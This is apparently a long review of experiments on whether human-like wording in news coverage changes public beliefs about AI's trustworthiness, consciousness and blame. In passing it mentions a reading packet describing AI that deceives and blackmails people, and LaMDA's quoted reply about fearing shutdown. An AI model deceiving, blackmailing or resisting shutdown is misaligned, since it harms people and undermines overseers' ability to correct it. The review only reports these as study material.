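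BF₀₁ = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has some effect

For loss of control, the pooled Bayes factor was 7.14, meaning the results were about seven times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who began by thinking both possibilities equally likely should now be 88 percent confident that there is no effect, and someone who began 80 percent sure that wording matters should now be about 64 percent confident that it doesn't.

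There was no evidence that wording affected any of the thirteen pooled outcomes. For twelve of them, the Bayes factors favored no effect and ranged from 3.82 to 9.17, which is moderate evidence by the usual convention (3 to 10). The Bayes factor for the thirteenth, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was 1.78, which is inconclusive (between 1/3 and 3).

The evidence is weaker for language models alone, the systems that chatbots run on. Seven of the thirteen outcomes favored no effect and six were inconclusive, including loss of control, at 1.94. The question about teachers leaned slightly towards an effect, at 1.60 in that direction. With thirteen outcomes, one such result could easily occur by chance.

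The size of a Bayes factor also depends on what "some effect" means, since an effect of half a point predicts different data from an effect of a twentieth. Hou and colleagues assumed that if wording mattered, its effects would follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation (τ) of one-eighth of the width of the scale. On a five-point question that is half a point. When the measured difference is close to zero, the Bayes factor is approximately

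BF₀₁ ≈ √(1 + τ²/s²)

where s is the standard error, or how far the measured difference would typically stray by chance. For AI's effect on society, among readers of the language model packets, s works out at about 0.076. With τ at 0.5, the formula gives 6.6, which matches the published 6.64. With τ at 0.25, it gives 3.4. The evidence against an effect almost halves because small effects, like no effect, would usually produce a difference near zero.

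The researchers reran their analysis for each technology with τ halved and described the results as generally consistent. All 17 results that had favored no effect still did, but only five still passed the threshold of 3. The experiment is therefore good evidence against effects of around half a point, but much weaker evidence against effects of a tenth of a point.

### The packet about dangers

Hou and colleagues included the packet about AI's dangers to check whether a single reading session could change people's minds, and it did. People who read it became less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favor of a change) and less confident in safety testing (36.87). Their views on loss of control did not clearly change (0.682), even though the packet described AI that deceives and blackmails people.

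The researchers compared participants' answers only with their own answers before reading, not with those of a control group. This makes the comparison less reliable where the questions changed, as they did in three sets. Before reading, participants judged mild statements about control, such as that AI systems "are able to influence people's opinions and decisions". Afterwards they judged more drastic ones, such as that humans may one day be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, presumably because the later statements are harder to agree with.

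The other four groups can serve as a rough control. Their agreement that humans may lose control fell by 0.54 points on average, compared with only 0.14 among readers of the danger packet. So the packet probably made people more worried about control, by about 0.4 points relative to the other groups. The same comparison makes the other two results a little stronger. Ratings of AI's effect on society rose by 0.10 on average in the four groups and fell by 0.40 after the danger packet, a gap of half a point. The gap for confidence in safety testing is also about half a point.

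Another result suggests that the survey could detect differences. Agreement about loss of control fell by roughly 0.35 among people who had read about language models and by 0.72 among people who had read about recommendation systems, a gap too large to put down to chance. Which technology people read about therefore affected these answers about ten times as much as wording did.

The danger packet shows that the survey was sensitive enough to detect a strong message, but it isn't a fair comparison with the wording change. The packet consisted of three alarming pieces, one centered on a famous scientist's regrets, and it was also full of human-like wording.

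### Did readers start writing differently?

Before and after reading, participants also described a picture of a person talking with a chatbot. A language model counted the human-like phrases in each description, and the researchers checked 100 of the descriptions by hand. If articles that describe chatbots in human-like terms lead readers to do the same, this language could spread without journalists.

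Among people who read about language models, the data were strong evidence against any difference between the two wordings, with a Bayes factor of about 18, the clearest null result in the study. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues report that human-like phrases became more common after people read the packet about dangers. They call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds. It would raise a 50 percent prior probability of a real increase to 73 percent. The pictures before and after reading were also different, and there was again no control group, so the second picture may have prompted more human-like descriptions regardless of the packet. This is too little evidence to conclude that alarming articles lead people to write about AI as if it were human.

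### What the study could have missed

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With 366 people in one group and 352 in the other, and the usual 5 percent significance level, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80 percent power is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/366 + 1/352) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations

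A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If someone picked one reader at random from each group, the reader from the higher-scoring group would have the higher score about 56 times in 100. For loss of control, the difference is about 0.16 points on the five-point scale. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would have gone undetected about three times in four. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding it.

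Even a small effect could matter. If half the public supports a policy, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the underlying attitude would raise support to about 54 percent. An experiment with a few hundred readers can't rule out a shift that small, though it does rule out a large effect from human-like wording in an ordinary article.

The participants had also already seen years of coverage, and 89 percent had used a chatbot, so another 40 minutes of one wording or the other adds little. Small effects might build up over many articles, as Hou and colleagues point out, but they might also fade or cancel out as people see both wordings. An experiment that showed people different articles every week for several months would test this better.

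Headlines are another gap in the evidence. The participants knew a quiz was coming, so they probably read for the substance. Somebody who glances at a notification that "ChatGPT admitted to fueling a man's delusions" may have only the wording to go on. But a headline exposes readers to far less of this wording than eight pages do, so it isn't obvious which would influence them more.

The human-like wording in the packets was also mild. The researchers chose neutral explainers about how the technology works, full of words such as "learn", "understand" and "think". The study didn't include the kind of story critics complain about most, in which a chatbot apologizes or "goes rogue".

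Finally, none of the thirteen outcomes measured trust or whether readers think AI has thoughts or feelings, though critics expect human-like wording to change both. The study instead measured policy views and opinions close to them, and even a real effect of wording might have become too small to detect by the time it reached those views.

### Choosing between products

The first experiment on descriptions of AI products was about trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two drones, two legal advisers and two health apps. They wrote a human-like and a machine-like description of each product, all under 80 words. Each participant saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like wording and the other in machine-like wording, and chose the one they would trust more. The two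 rounds had 954 participants in total. Some chose for themselves, some judged which product would give most users better results, and some did both.

When people chose for themselves, they picked the product described in human-like wording 2,544 times and the other one 2,441 times (51 percent to 49). The split was almost identical when they judged for users in general. Neither difference was statistically significant. With a rough margin of error, the true figure for personal trust is between 49.6 and 52.4 percent, so the average effect on these choices can't be large.

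Preferences differed between some products. People preferred the human-like wording for personal assistants and for a pair of recommendation systems, one of which gave financial tips. In the first round, they preferred the machine-like wording for drones. To check whether the kind of wording was responsible, the researchers swapped kinds between products in the second round. Words about thinking, which had seemed to attract people in the first round, no longer did so when used for tutoring and shopping apps. People still favored the assistants and recommendation systems, which were now described with a different kind of human-like wording. So the product seems to have mattered more than the kind of wording.

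Many participants gave reasons that had nothing to do with wording. One would trust AI more to carry goods than to carry people. Others disliked both products and picked the one that could do less damage if it failed. A forced choice between two different products mostly measures opinions about the products, so the verbs used to describe them can have little effect on the result.

Two of the researchers, Inie and Bender, had worried that human-like wording would increase trust, but their published result doesn't support this. They therefore probably didn't design the experiment to find no effect. They conclude that "anthropomorphism" covers several kinds of wording that may influence different people differently. This is plausible, but it makes the original worry harder to test.

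### When machine-like wording raises trust

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) tested whether describing a chatbot as human-like changes what readers think of it. In August 2025, 862 people in Germany read a news-style article about a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Every version reported a study in which medical staff preferred the chatbot's answers to doctors' in 79 percent of cases. Some versions added a paragraph about the chatbot's human-like qualities, some added one about its machine-like qualities, and some had neither. The researchers also varied whether the article stressed risks or progress.

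Among readers of the article that stressed risks, the machine-like paragraph raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale compared with no paragraph. It also raised their ratings of how useful such systems are by 0.45 and their intention to use one by 0.41. The human-like paragraph raised trust by 0.28, but this effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

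Among readers of the article that stressed progress, the machine-like paragraph made no difference to trust. In the statistical model, its gain of 0.48 applies only to the article that stressed risk, and a separate term of −0.48 cancels it for the progress article. The human-like paragraph's effect was slightly negative for the progress article (0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12). The abstract reports that machine-like wording increased trust but doesn't mention that this was true only for the risk article. The researchers suggest that a reassuring paragraph helps after people have read about dangers and is redundant after they have read about benefits.

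The two texts that Silva Luna and colleagues compared differ in their claims as well as their wording. In the full versions, published in a supplement, the machine-like paragraph describes the chatbot's answers as free of prejudice, emotional distortion and tiredness. It also praises the chatbot's mechanical precision and adds that stressed humans overlook important details. The human-like paragraph describes patients who feel heard and understood, and notes that the AI has no real emotions. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of emphasis framing than a test of verb choice. Two of the questions that the researchers used to explain the effect, on whether the chatbot was "precise like a machine" and whether it worked without errors, nearly repeat the machine-like paragraph.

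Many participants also seem not to have answered carefully. Before the study, the researchers planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block, but that rule would have removed 73.5 percent of participants. They reasonably relaxed it to five blocks or more before looking at the results.

In a second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot about devices that connect the brain to a computer. Half talked to Kai, which had a human picture and a warm style, and half to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and a factual style. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, but trusted it no more than InfoBot and found it no more useful. The experiment tested how chatbots are designed, not how journalists describe them. It shows that people can warm to a chatbot without trusting it more, although critics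 often treat the two as one effect.

### Trustworthy cars and robot doctors

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can deserve trust, since trust seems to involve expecting goodwill. Some prefer to call a good machine reliable. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether the choice of word matters to drivers. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about three situations involving driver-assistance AI.

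The label made no detectable difference to how accountable or blameworthy people thought the AI was, or to their confidence in using it. Average blame was 3.50 out of 5 in one group and 3.52 in the other. Overall acceptance of the technology didn't differ either. The "trustworthy" group gave higher ratings on two of eight separate questions, which asked whether the AI would be easy to learn to use and whether such technologies "care about our well-being". Only the second difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

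Dorsch and Deroy's text about trustworthy AI stated that such systems should care about ethical norms. Participants who then agreed that AI cares about people may have been repeating what they had just read, which is a good reason to be careful with this result.

Xu and Jiang (2025), in *The effects of anthropomorphic framing on senior news consumers' attitudes*, found that human-like wording made older people in China like medical robots more. They recruited 37 people and analyzed the answers of 32, aged 55 to 89. Each watched two videos of about a minute, adapted from real news reports, one about a surgical robot and the other about a robot that guides hospital visitors. One video used human-like wording and the other machine-like wording. The human-like script called the machine a "robot doctor" with a brain and eyes, while the machine-like script described a mechanical device with a storage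 system and a control console.

The average attitude score was 17.97 after the human-like video and 17.16 after the machine-like one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029) but small compared with the variation between people, and the sample was very small, at 32 people. One researcher read the questions aloud, explained them and wrote down the answers, so that researcher's expectations could have influenced the results. Both videos were also positive about the robots. A "robot doctor" that seems friendly in a success story might seem frightening in a story about a botched operation.

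### Do readers see a mind?

Two experiments directly tested whether a description changes how much of a mind people think AI has. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports one run in November 2024 with 470 participants. Three groups each watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and a fourth group watched no video. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

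People who watched the companion video attributed more of a mind to language models than any other group did. The researchers found the same in a second study with 604 people nine months later. The machine and tool videos changed other attitudes, such as trust, but did not change how much of a mind people attributed to the models, compared with no video. If this holds for news articles, describing a chatbot as a machine, as critics favor, may avoid adding to people's belief that it has a mind but won't remove the belief they already have.

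Besides using human-like verbs, the companion video argued that language models are capable enough to be real social partners with intentions of their own. Persuading people with that argument is different from influencing them through word choice.

*Mindful Explanations* (Hindennach, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 199 participants read a short story about an AI model that runs a farm's potato fields and picks a fertilizer that poisons the groundwater. One version explained that the model "can make decisions" and "considers" the side effect. Another explained that it performs calculations and that information about the side effect influences its output. A third gave no explanation. People who read the first version rated the model as more aware of the potential harm than people who got no explanation, by 0.84 standard deviations. With the calculating version, the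 rise was only 0.23 and could have been chance.

That is four times the smallest effect that Hou and colleagues had a good chance of detecting, and it came from a couple of phrases. But telling readers that "the model considers this" nearly gives them the answer to whether the model was aware. Some may have reasonably taken the phrase as a fact about the story. It would take separate evidence to show whether seeing the model as aware also changes whom people hold responsible.

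### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest pattern is that a text changes readers' answers to questions that closely resemble it. People who read that AI should care about ethics agree that it cares, and people who read that a model considers the harm agree that it is aware of it. People who watch a video about AI companions with intentions become more likely to attribute intentions to AI. Hou and colleagues asked questions less closely related to the wording, such as whether AI is good for society, and found almost no effect.

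This pattern has two possible explanations, and the experiments can't show which is correct. The wording may give readers a real belief about AI's mind that has little influence on their wider opinions. Or participants may pick up the vocabulary for a few minutes and repeat it when a question prompts them to. Researchers could test the second explanation by asking the same questions a week later.

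The studies also differ greatly in how strong a contrast they tested. Hou et al. and Inie et al. tried to keep the facts constant, and both found no overall effect. Silva Luna et al. added whole paragraphs with new claims, and Chen et al. used videos built around opposing messages. Both found larger effects. The exceptions are the two smallest studies, Hindennach et al. and Xu and Jiang, which changed relatively little and still found effects. Small studies find large effects partly because only large effects can reach statistical significance in them, so these two most need repeating with more people.

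"Machine-like" means different things in different studies. In the German article it meant precise, tireless and unprejudiced, and it raised trust in some readers. The machine video in the study by Chen and colleagues explained how language models generate text. In their second study, people who had seen it were less likely to rely on a chatbot's answers when those answers were logically inconsistent. Critics who want to reduce excessive trust should therefore ask journalists to explain how a system works and where it fails. Removing human-like verbs but praising the machine's objectivity could increase that trust.

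The effect of wording may also depend on the kind of product, as it did for Inie and colleagues. Xu and Jiang summarize earlier experiments with robots, which had mixed results. In one, people gave more to a robot after reading a machine-like description. In another, a human-like description made employees trust a robot colleague more if they saw it as a partner, but less if they saw it as a rival. If the second result holds for chatbots, the same human-like verb could reassure a student who uses one as a tutor and worry a translator who expects one to take over their job.

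The evidence so far doesn't support the idea, implied by the main theory of anthropomorphism, that wording only influences people who know little about AI. Inie and colleagues found no link between people's knowledge of computers and their preference for either wording. In both German experiments, people with more AI competence, a combined measure of attitudes, knowledge and use, trusted AI much more from the start, but the descriptions and designs influenced them about as much as they influenced others. These tests are weak, because detecting a difference between two groups' reactions takes far more people than detecting the reaction itself, and the competence measure doesn't separate understanding AI from liking it. Hou and colleagues' study can't settle the question either, because it excluded everyone who had studied computer science.

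## Does reading a chatbot's own words change what people believe about it?

Readers can doubt a reporter who writes "the chatbot wants to be free". But when a newspaper prints the chatbot's reply, "I want to be free", they have to judge for themselves a sentence that a person with that wish would write. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives some people an interview with a chatbot and others an ordinary report of the same facts. The closest study asked people to rate short passages that a chatbot had produced.

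### Which passages seem conscious

For *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Kang, Yun and colleagues held 39 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus and picked out 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, such as fluency, knowledge and empathy. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew an AI had produced the text, read a short explanation of consciousness and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage.

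The researchers fitted a separate equation to each person's 99 ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × (score on feature 1) + … + b₈ × (score on feature 8)

Each b is how much a feature raised or lowered that person's ratings when the other seven features stayed the same. For 82 of the 123 people, the eight features together predicted the ratings better than chance. Self-reflection, meaning text in which the AI describes itself as a distinct entity with inner states, raised the ratings given by 39 of them. Text expressing the AI's own emotions raised the ratings given by 35, and displays of knowledge lowered the ratings given by 39.

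Recognising the user's sadness did little to make the AI seem more conscious, but describing its own sadness made it seem more so. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to see consciousness in text "linguistic pareidolia", after the way people see faces in clouds. They expect self-reference, emotional expression and coherence to trigger it. Kang's results support the first two. Fluency, the feature closest to coherence, made the AI seem more conscious to some people and less to others.

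AI interviews contain many of the features that raised the ratings. In its reply about fearing shutdown, LaMDA described its own emotion and reflected on its own state. Interviewers rarely ask for the kind of knowledgeable answer that lowered the ratings, such as one about tax law. A cautious answer may not make a chatbot seem much less conscious. In its hedged reply to Dawkins, Claude denied nothing and discussed itself at length, which counts as self-reflection under Kang's definition. A company that trains its chatbot to hedge about consciousness could therefore make it seem more conscious, but this is only a guess because the study didn't test hedged answers separately.

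The study has weaknesses as evidence about newspaper readers. Kang and colleagues did not write matched passages that differed in only one feature, so self-reflective passages may also have differed from the others in topic or length. They took the median of the three researchers' scores and describe a procedure for disagreements of more than four points, which can't occur on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated 99 excerpts in a row without a headline, an article or a journalist's comments. The ratings compare passages with each other, so they can't show whether people believed more in AI consciousness after the survey than before it.

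At the end, participants rated how likely it was that the AI was conscious. Only 11 of the 123 chose the lowest answer, and Kang and colleagues conclude that more than 90 percent saw some possibility. The average was 3.3 out of 5, which could easily mean "I don't know". People who knew more about language models gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.34), as did people who used chatbots more (0.31). The inoculation idea predicts the opposite, but these correlations may arise because people who already find chatbots impressive read about them and use them more.

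### How far a chatbot's claims move people

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, cite an experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which people credited ChatGPT with more mental capacities after seeing as few as three of its answers. It therefore seems likely that a chatbot's words have some effect on what people believe about it, though the size of that effect is harder to establish.

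*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an experiment in which Caviola and Allen gave GPT-4 hidden instructions to act as if it could feel. Participants played a game in which they could earn more money by "harming" the AI. If they harmed it, it described its pain vividly and at length and begged them to stop. If they didn't, it described its gratitude. These were much stronger emotional appeals than any newspaper prints. Participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer before and after the game, on a scale where 100 meant comparable to a human. The average rose from 9.5 to 15.1, so most people seem to have taken the pleading as an act.

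However, the average would also have risen by 5.6 points if one person in ten had moved up 56 points and the rest had not moved. For a story with millions of readers, a strong effect on a few might matter more than a slight effect on everyone, particularly if those few are prone to delusions.

Other evidence suggests that most people are hard to persuade that an AI has feelings. Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine a colleague in the year 2200 called Emma, who is revealed to be an AI after an hour-long video call. They told participants that experts unanimously agreed Emma had real feelings. Even so, 70 percent thought an ant had more feeling than Emma. An imagined call may be much less convincing than a real one. But if people remain doubtful in a thought experiment where all the experts agree, a chatbot's claims quoted in a newspaper probably won't persuade many either.

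Hardly anyone in Kang's study chose the lowest rating, and the contrast with these figures may partly reflect the different questions. Kang and colleagues asked how likely AI consciousness was, while Allen and Caviola asked how much the AI could suffer compared with a person. Someone could reasonably answer "possibly" to the first and "hardly at all" to the second. A five-point scale also makes the middle an easy choice, and Kang's participants had just spent 99 questions thinking about whether an AI seemed conscious.

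It is also unclear whether such a rating reflects a real belief. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes genuine beliefs from verbal endorsements, in which people agree with a statement without believing it. The distinction matters for the critics' argument because someone who only endorses the words has less reason to rely on the machine. Researchers can partly address this problem by observing what people do.

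### A conscious adviser or a clever one

Colombatto and colleagues studied 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, then its capacity for 20 particular mental states. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers knew how accurate it was. It was correct 62.5 percent of the time, almost the same rate as the participants' own first answers.

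People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. The 20 mental states fell into two groups: intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence accepted its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience accepted it slightly less often. Most participants rated the two very differently, at 59 on average for intelligence and 12 for experience.

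People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported trusting it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they didn't act on that trust when a question had a right answer. Critics who fear that people will trust a chatbot too much if it seems to have feelings are therefore at most half right.

Together with Kang's results, this suggests that an AI interview may display the wrong qualities for winning trust in a chatbot's facts. People tend to see a chatbot as more conscious when it talks about fears and longings and less conscious when it displays knowledge, but they tend to take its advice when it seems intelligent. Combining the two studies is speculative, because both measured associations and they used different countries and models. The result may also apply only to factual quizzes. Colombatto and colleagues point out that people may care more about whether an adviser can feel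 when the advice is about relationships or mental health, which are also the conversations that worry critics most.

### Telling people what the chatbot wants

The headline of a printed interview, and often an introduction, suggests what kind of character the reader is about to meet. In the closest experiment on such a suggestion, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*) told people either that a mental health chatbot cared about them, that it would try to manipulate them, or that it had no motives. Everyone then talked to it for up to half an hour. For 160 people the chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, and for another 150 it was a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program.

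The table shows average ratings out of 7.

| What the researchers said | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: empathetic | ELIZA: trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 5.24 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 2.02 |

With GPT-3, a one-sentence introduction produced a 1.32-point gap in trust between the "caring" and "manipulative" groups, or about 0.8 standard deviations. That is far larger than any effect Hou and colleagues found from eight pages of human-like wording. With ELIZA, the introduction made no difference. The program's replies made no sense, and nearly everyone found it useless, even when the introduction described its motives kindly. An introduction seems to affect how people interpret a conversation when the replies make enough sense to be read in more than one way, as those in printed interviews usually do.

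According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 percent of the people who heard that the chatbot was caring came to believe it, but only 44 percent of those who heard that it was manipulative did. Readers might also doubt alarming headlines. But the people warned of manipulation had a harmless conversation that contradicted the warning, while someone who reads Sydney's declaration of love under a headline with a devil emoji sees the warning confirmed.

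The gap in trust grew to 2.79 points when the researchers grouped people by what they had concluded about the chatbot. This is weaker evidence, because people who disliked the chatbot for some other reason could have decided afterwards that it was manipulative. The same problem affects the study's "feedback loop". MIT News reports that people who believed the chatbot cared became more positive as they talked, and that its replies did too. But the clear trend in the published data is among people who thought the chatbot was manipulative, where both their messages and its replies became more negative. The messages of people who thought it was caring showed no reliable change.

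A later experiment found much less of an effect. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, had 280 Italians read a history of AI, a technical account of what AI can do, or a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then imagined using AI in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Neither text about AI raised trust noticeably above the recipe. Trust depended far more on what the AI was for, and was lowest for relationships. With fewer than 100 readers per group, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as in the 2023 study.

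Both results can be true. Pataranutaporn and colleagues made a claim about the intentions of the chatbot people were about to use, then asked them whether it was trustworthy. Guidi and colleagues gave people general background and asked about systems they had not seen. An AI interview resembles the first study because it makes specific claims about one named product, but it also resembles the second because its readers usually don't go on to use the product under observation.

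### Two kinds of trust

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) separates cognitive trust, a judgment that an adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, a feeling that the adviser is warm and means well. A patient may have cognitive trust in a brusque surgeon and affective trust in a kind friend who knows no medicine.

In one experiment, 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code name, and a chatty or machine-like style, which made eight versions in all. Participants rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it in different ways, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

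The eight designs slightly changed how human the chatbot seemed but made no detectable difference to either kind of trust the study measured. Human-likeness was linked to trust only when the researchers compared people by how human they *felt* the chatbot was. Somebody who enjoys talking to chatbots may give high marks on every question, so that comparison can't establish the abstract's claim that human-likeness indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust.

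Even taken at face value, the routes from human-likeness to risk pull in different directions. The published coefficients allow a rough sum, where each figure is the change in perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, that goes with seeing the chatbot as one point more human:

| Route | Calculation | Change in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | 0.218 × (−0.359) | −0.078 |
| Through affective trust | 0.401 × 0.105 | +0.042 |
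| Not through trust | | +0.120 |
| Total | | +0.084 |

People who saw the chatbot as more human thought it more competent, which went with seeing less risk. They also felt more warmth towards it, which went with seeing slightly more risk, and there was a further rise in perceived risk that trust doesn't explain. Overall, they saw the advice as very slightly riskier. Only one of these three routes therefore fits the finding that human-likeness calms people. The evidence is weakest on the effect of the chatbot's design itself.

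The calming route was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance. This is some of the better support for the theory that people lean on human-likeness when they lack other knowledge, but people rated their own knowledge, and of finance rather than AI.

The study found no effect of design on trust, but that doesn't rule one out. The most human-like version scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the most machine-like one. If each point of human-likeness raises cognitive trust by 0.218 points, the expected gain in trust is about 0.12 points (0.57 × 0.218), which is too small to detect reliably with groups of about 157 people.

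### From the chat window to the page

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* lists appearance, voice and communication style among the things that affect how much of a mind people see in an AI. A printed interview leaves out the face and the voice but keeps the style. Style also did more than the photo to make Reani's chatbot seem human, while the name had no effect. So print may preserve more of the impression of a mind than one would expect.

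A bigger difference is that readers don't take part in the conversation. A chatbot that responds to someone's own worries may form a bond with them that it can't form with a reader. Users can also test it with questions they know the answers to. Readers can't enter a feedback loop with the chatbot, because their kindness or hostility doesn't change the transcript. This suggests that reading an interview has a weaker effect than having a conversation. Even in conversation, the warmer chatbot in the German experiment with Kai and InfoBot produced a stronger personal connection but no more trust.

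Newspapers' selection of conversations has the opposite effect. Reani's participants had an ordinary exchange about savings, but newspapers print conversations because they are extraordinary. Roose's readers saw his strangest two hours with Bing, whereas a user who gets one odd reply among a hundred dull ones can tell that it is unusual.

The outcomes also differ. In Reani's study, "risk" meant the risk of following one investment tip. Someone who finishes the Sydney transcript may instead be deciding whether they are afraid of AI, or whether governments should do something about it. A chatbot's manner could affect those judgments quite differently.

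### The missing experiment

*AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review, describes the causes of people's belief in AI consciousness as "only sparsely studied", and the effect of published AI interviews is a good example. Researchers could test this effect directly with a single published conversation, such as Roose's with Sydney. One group would read the exchange as printed, including Roose's questions. A second would read only the striking replies. A third would read a report of the same events in mechanical terms, saying that the program produced text about wanting to be free after the reporter asked it to imagine a hidden self. A fourth would read an unrelated article.

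Comparing the first group with the third would show whether first-person wording matters when the facts are the same. Comparing the first with the second would show whether seeing the questions protects readers, which is the main argument for printing full transcripts. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers should ask separately about the chatbot's feelings and its intelligence, since beliefs about the two seem to be linked to trust in opposite directions. They should also report both the average change in belief and how many readers changed their minds a lot.

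## Does human-like wording shift blame from companies to machines?

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a restaurant accident in which either Mrs. Smith was the doer ("she toppled the candle") or no one was ("the candle toppled"). Students who read the first version blamed her more, by an average of 4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7, and wanted her to pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, $935 against $689. In another experiment, the researchers told readers how much blame an independent panel had given her, and those who read the version with her as the doer still charged her about $153 more.

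Linguists explain this by what people expect of a grammatical subject. In a sentence where one thing acts on another, the subject is typically a being that means to act, knows what it is doing and causes the result. Readers use such cues to picture the event, and if they picture someone acting deliberately, they have someone to blame. "The candle toppled" doesn't mention anyone who acted, although readers can still work out who knocked it.

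Readers may also have good reason to infer blame from a verb with a doer, because speakers who use one often think somebody is at fault. In an experiment from *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional more often chose verbs with a doer, and people who chose such verbs tended to demand more money for the damage.

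Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, confirmed the candle result in English by repeating both experiments with a larger sample of Americans. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and no effect on how much money participants thought the person should pay.

The complaint about AI coverage is that it shifts blame from companies to machines, and Mrs. Smith's case can't test that because it involved no company. A better precedent is Fausey and Boroditsky's experiment on the 2004 Super Bowl show, in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Some of the 589 participants read that he "tore part of the bodice", others that "part of the bodice tore". Those who read the first version gave Timberlake 39 percent of the blame, compared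 with 30 percent among those who read the second. Nearly all of the difference came from the share assigned to chance, which was 34 percent instead of 43. Jackson's share hardly changed, and neither did the fine people wanted for the broadcaster, CBS. The wording therefore increased the blame on Timberlake without reducing it for the company, though a network's tie to a singer is looser than a software maker's tie to its product.

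### Dr. A.I. in two versions

Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor wrote the Dr. A.I. story for *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They expected human-like wording to make people blame the AI more and its maker less, especially people with little experience of AI. The two versions of the story differ as follows.

| Part of the story | Human-like version | Machine-like version |
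|---|---|---|
| Who attracts attention in 2023 | Dr. A.I. | Health A.I., the company |
| Purpose | Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice | Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" it |
| Basis of the advice | "what it knew" about users | "the company's data" about users |
| The mistake | Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure | The recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |
| Ending | One person dies, and families prepare to sue Health A.I. | The same |

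Petersen and Almor recruited 157 psychology and linguistics students. They dropped 35 who did not finish or who badly misremembered the story, which left 122. Each participant rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100, and then rated their own experience with AI.

Petersen and Almor report that human-like wording led readers at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible, but led only less experienced readers to hold the AI more responsible. They conclude that such wording is dangerous because even experienced people may "fail to hold AI companies accountable".

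### Checking the result

The average ratings don't show this.

| Responsibility of | Human-like version (57 people) | Machine-like version (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The AI's rating was less than a point higher after the human-like version. The company's was almost three points higher, although the complaint is that such wording shifts blame away from companies. With groups this small, the true effect on the AI's rating could be anything from about −12 to +13 points. The data are also compatible with a fall in the company's rating, but of no more than about 5 points.

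Petersen and Almor answer that averages mislead here because many people chose 0, 50 or 100. This is fair, since an average of 49 can come from one group that blames the AI completely and another that doesn't blame it at all. But the medians barely differ either, at 50 and 50 for the AI and 72 and 71 for the company.

Their conclusions rest instead on a regression model for ranked answers. In simplified form, it is

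tendency to give a higher rating = a × wording + b × experience + c × (wording × experience)

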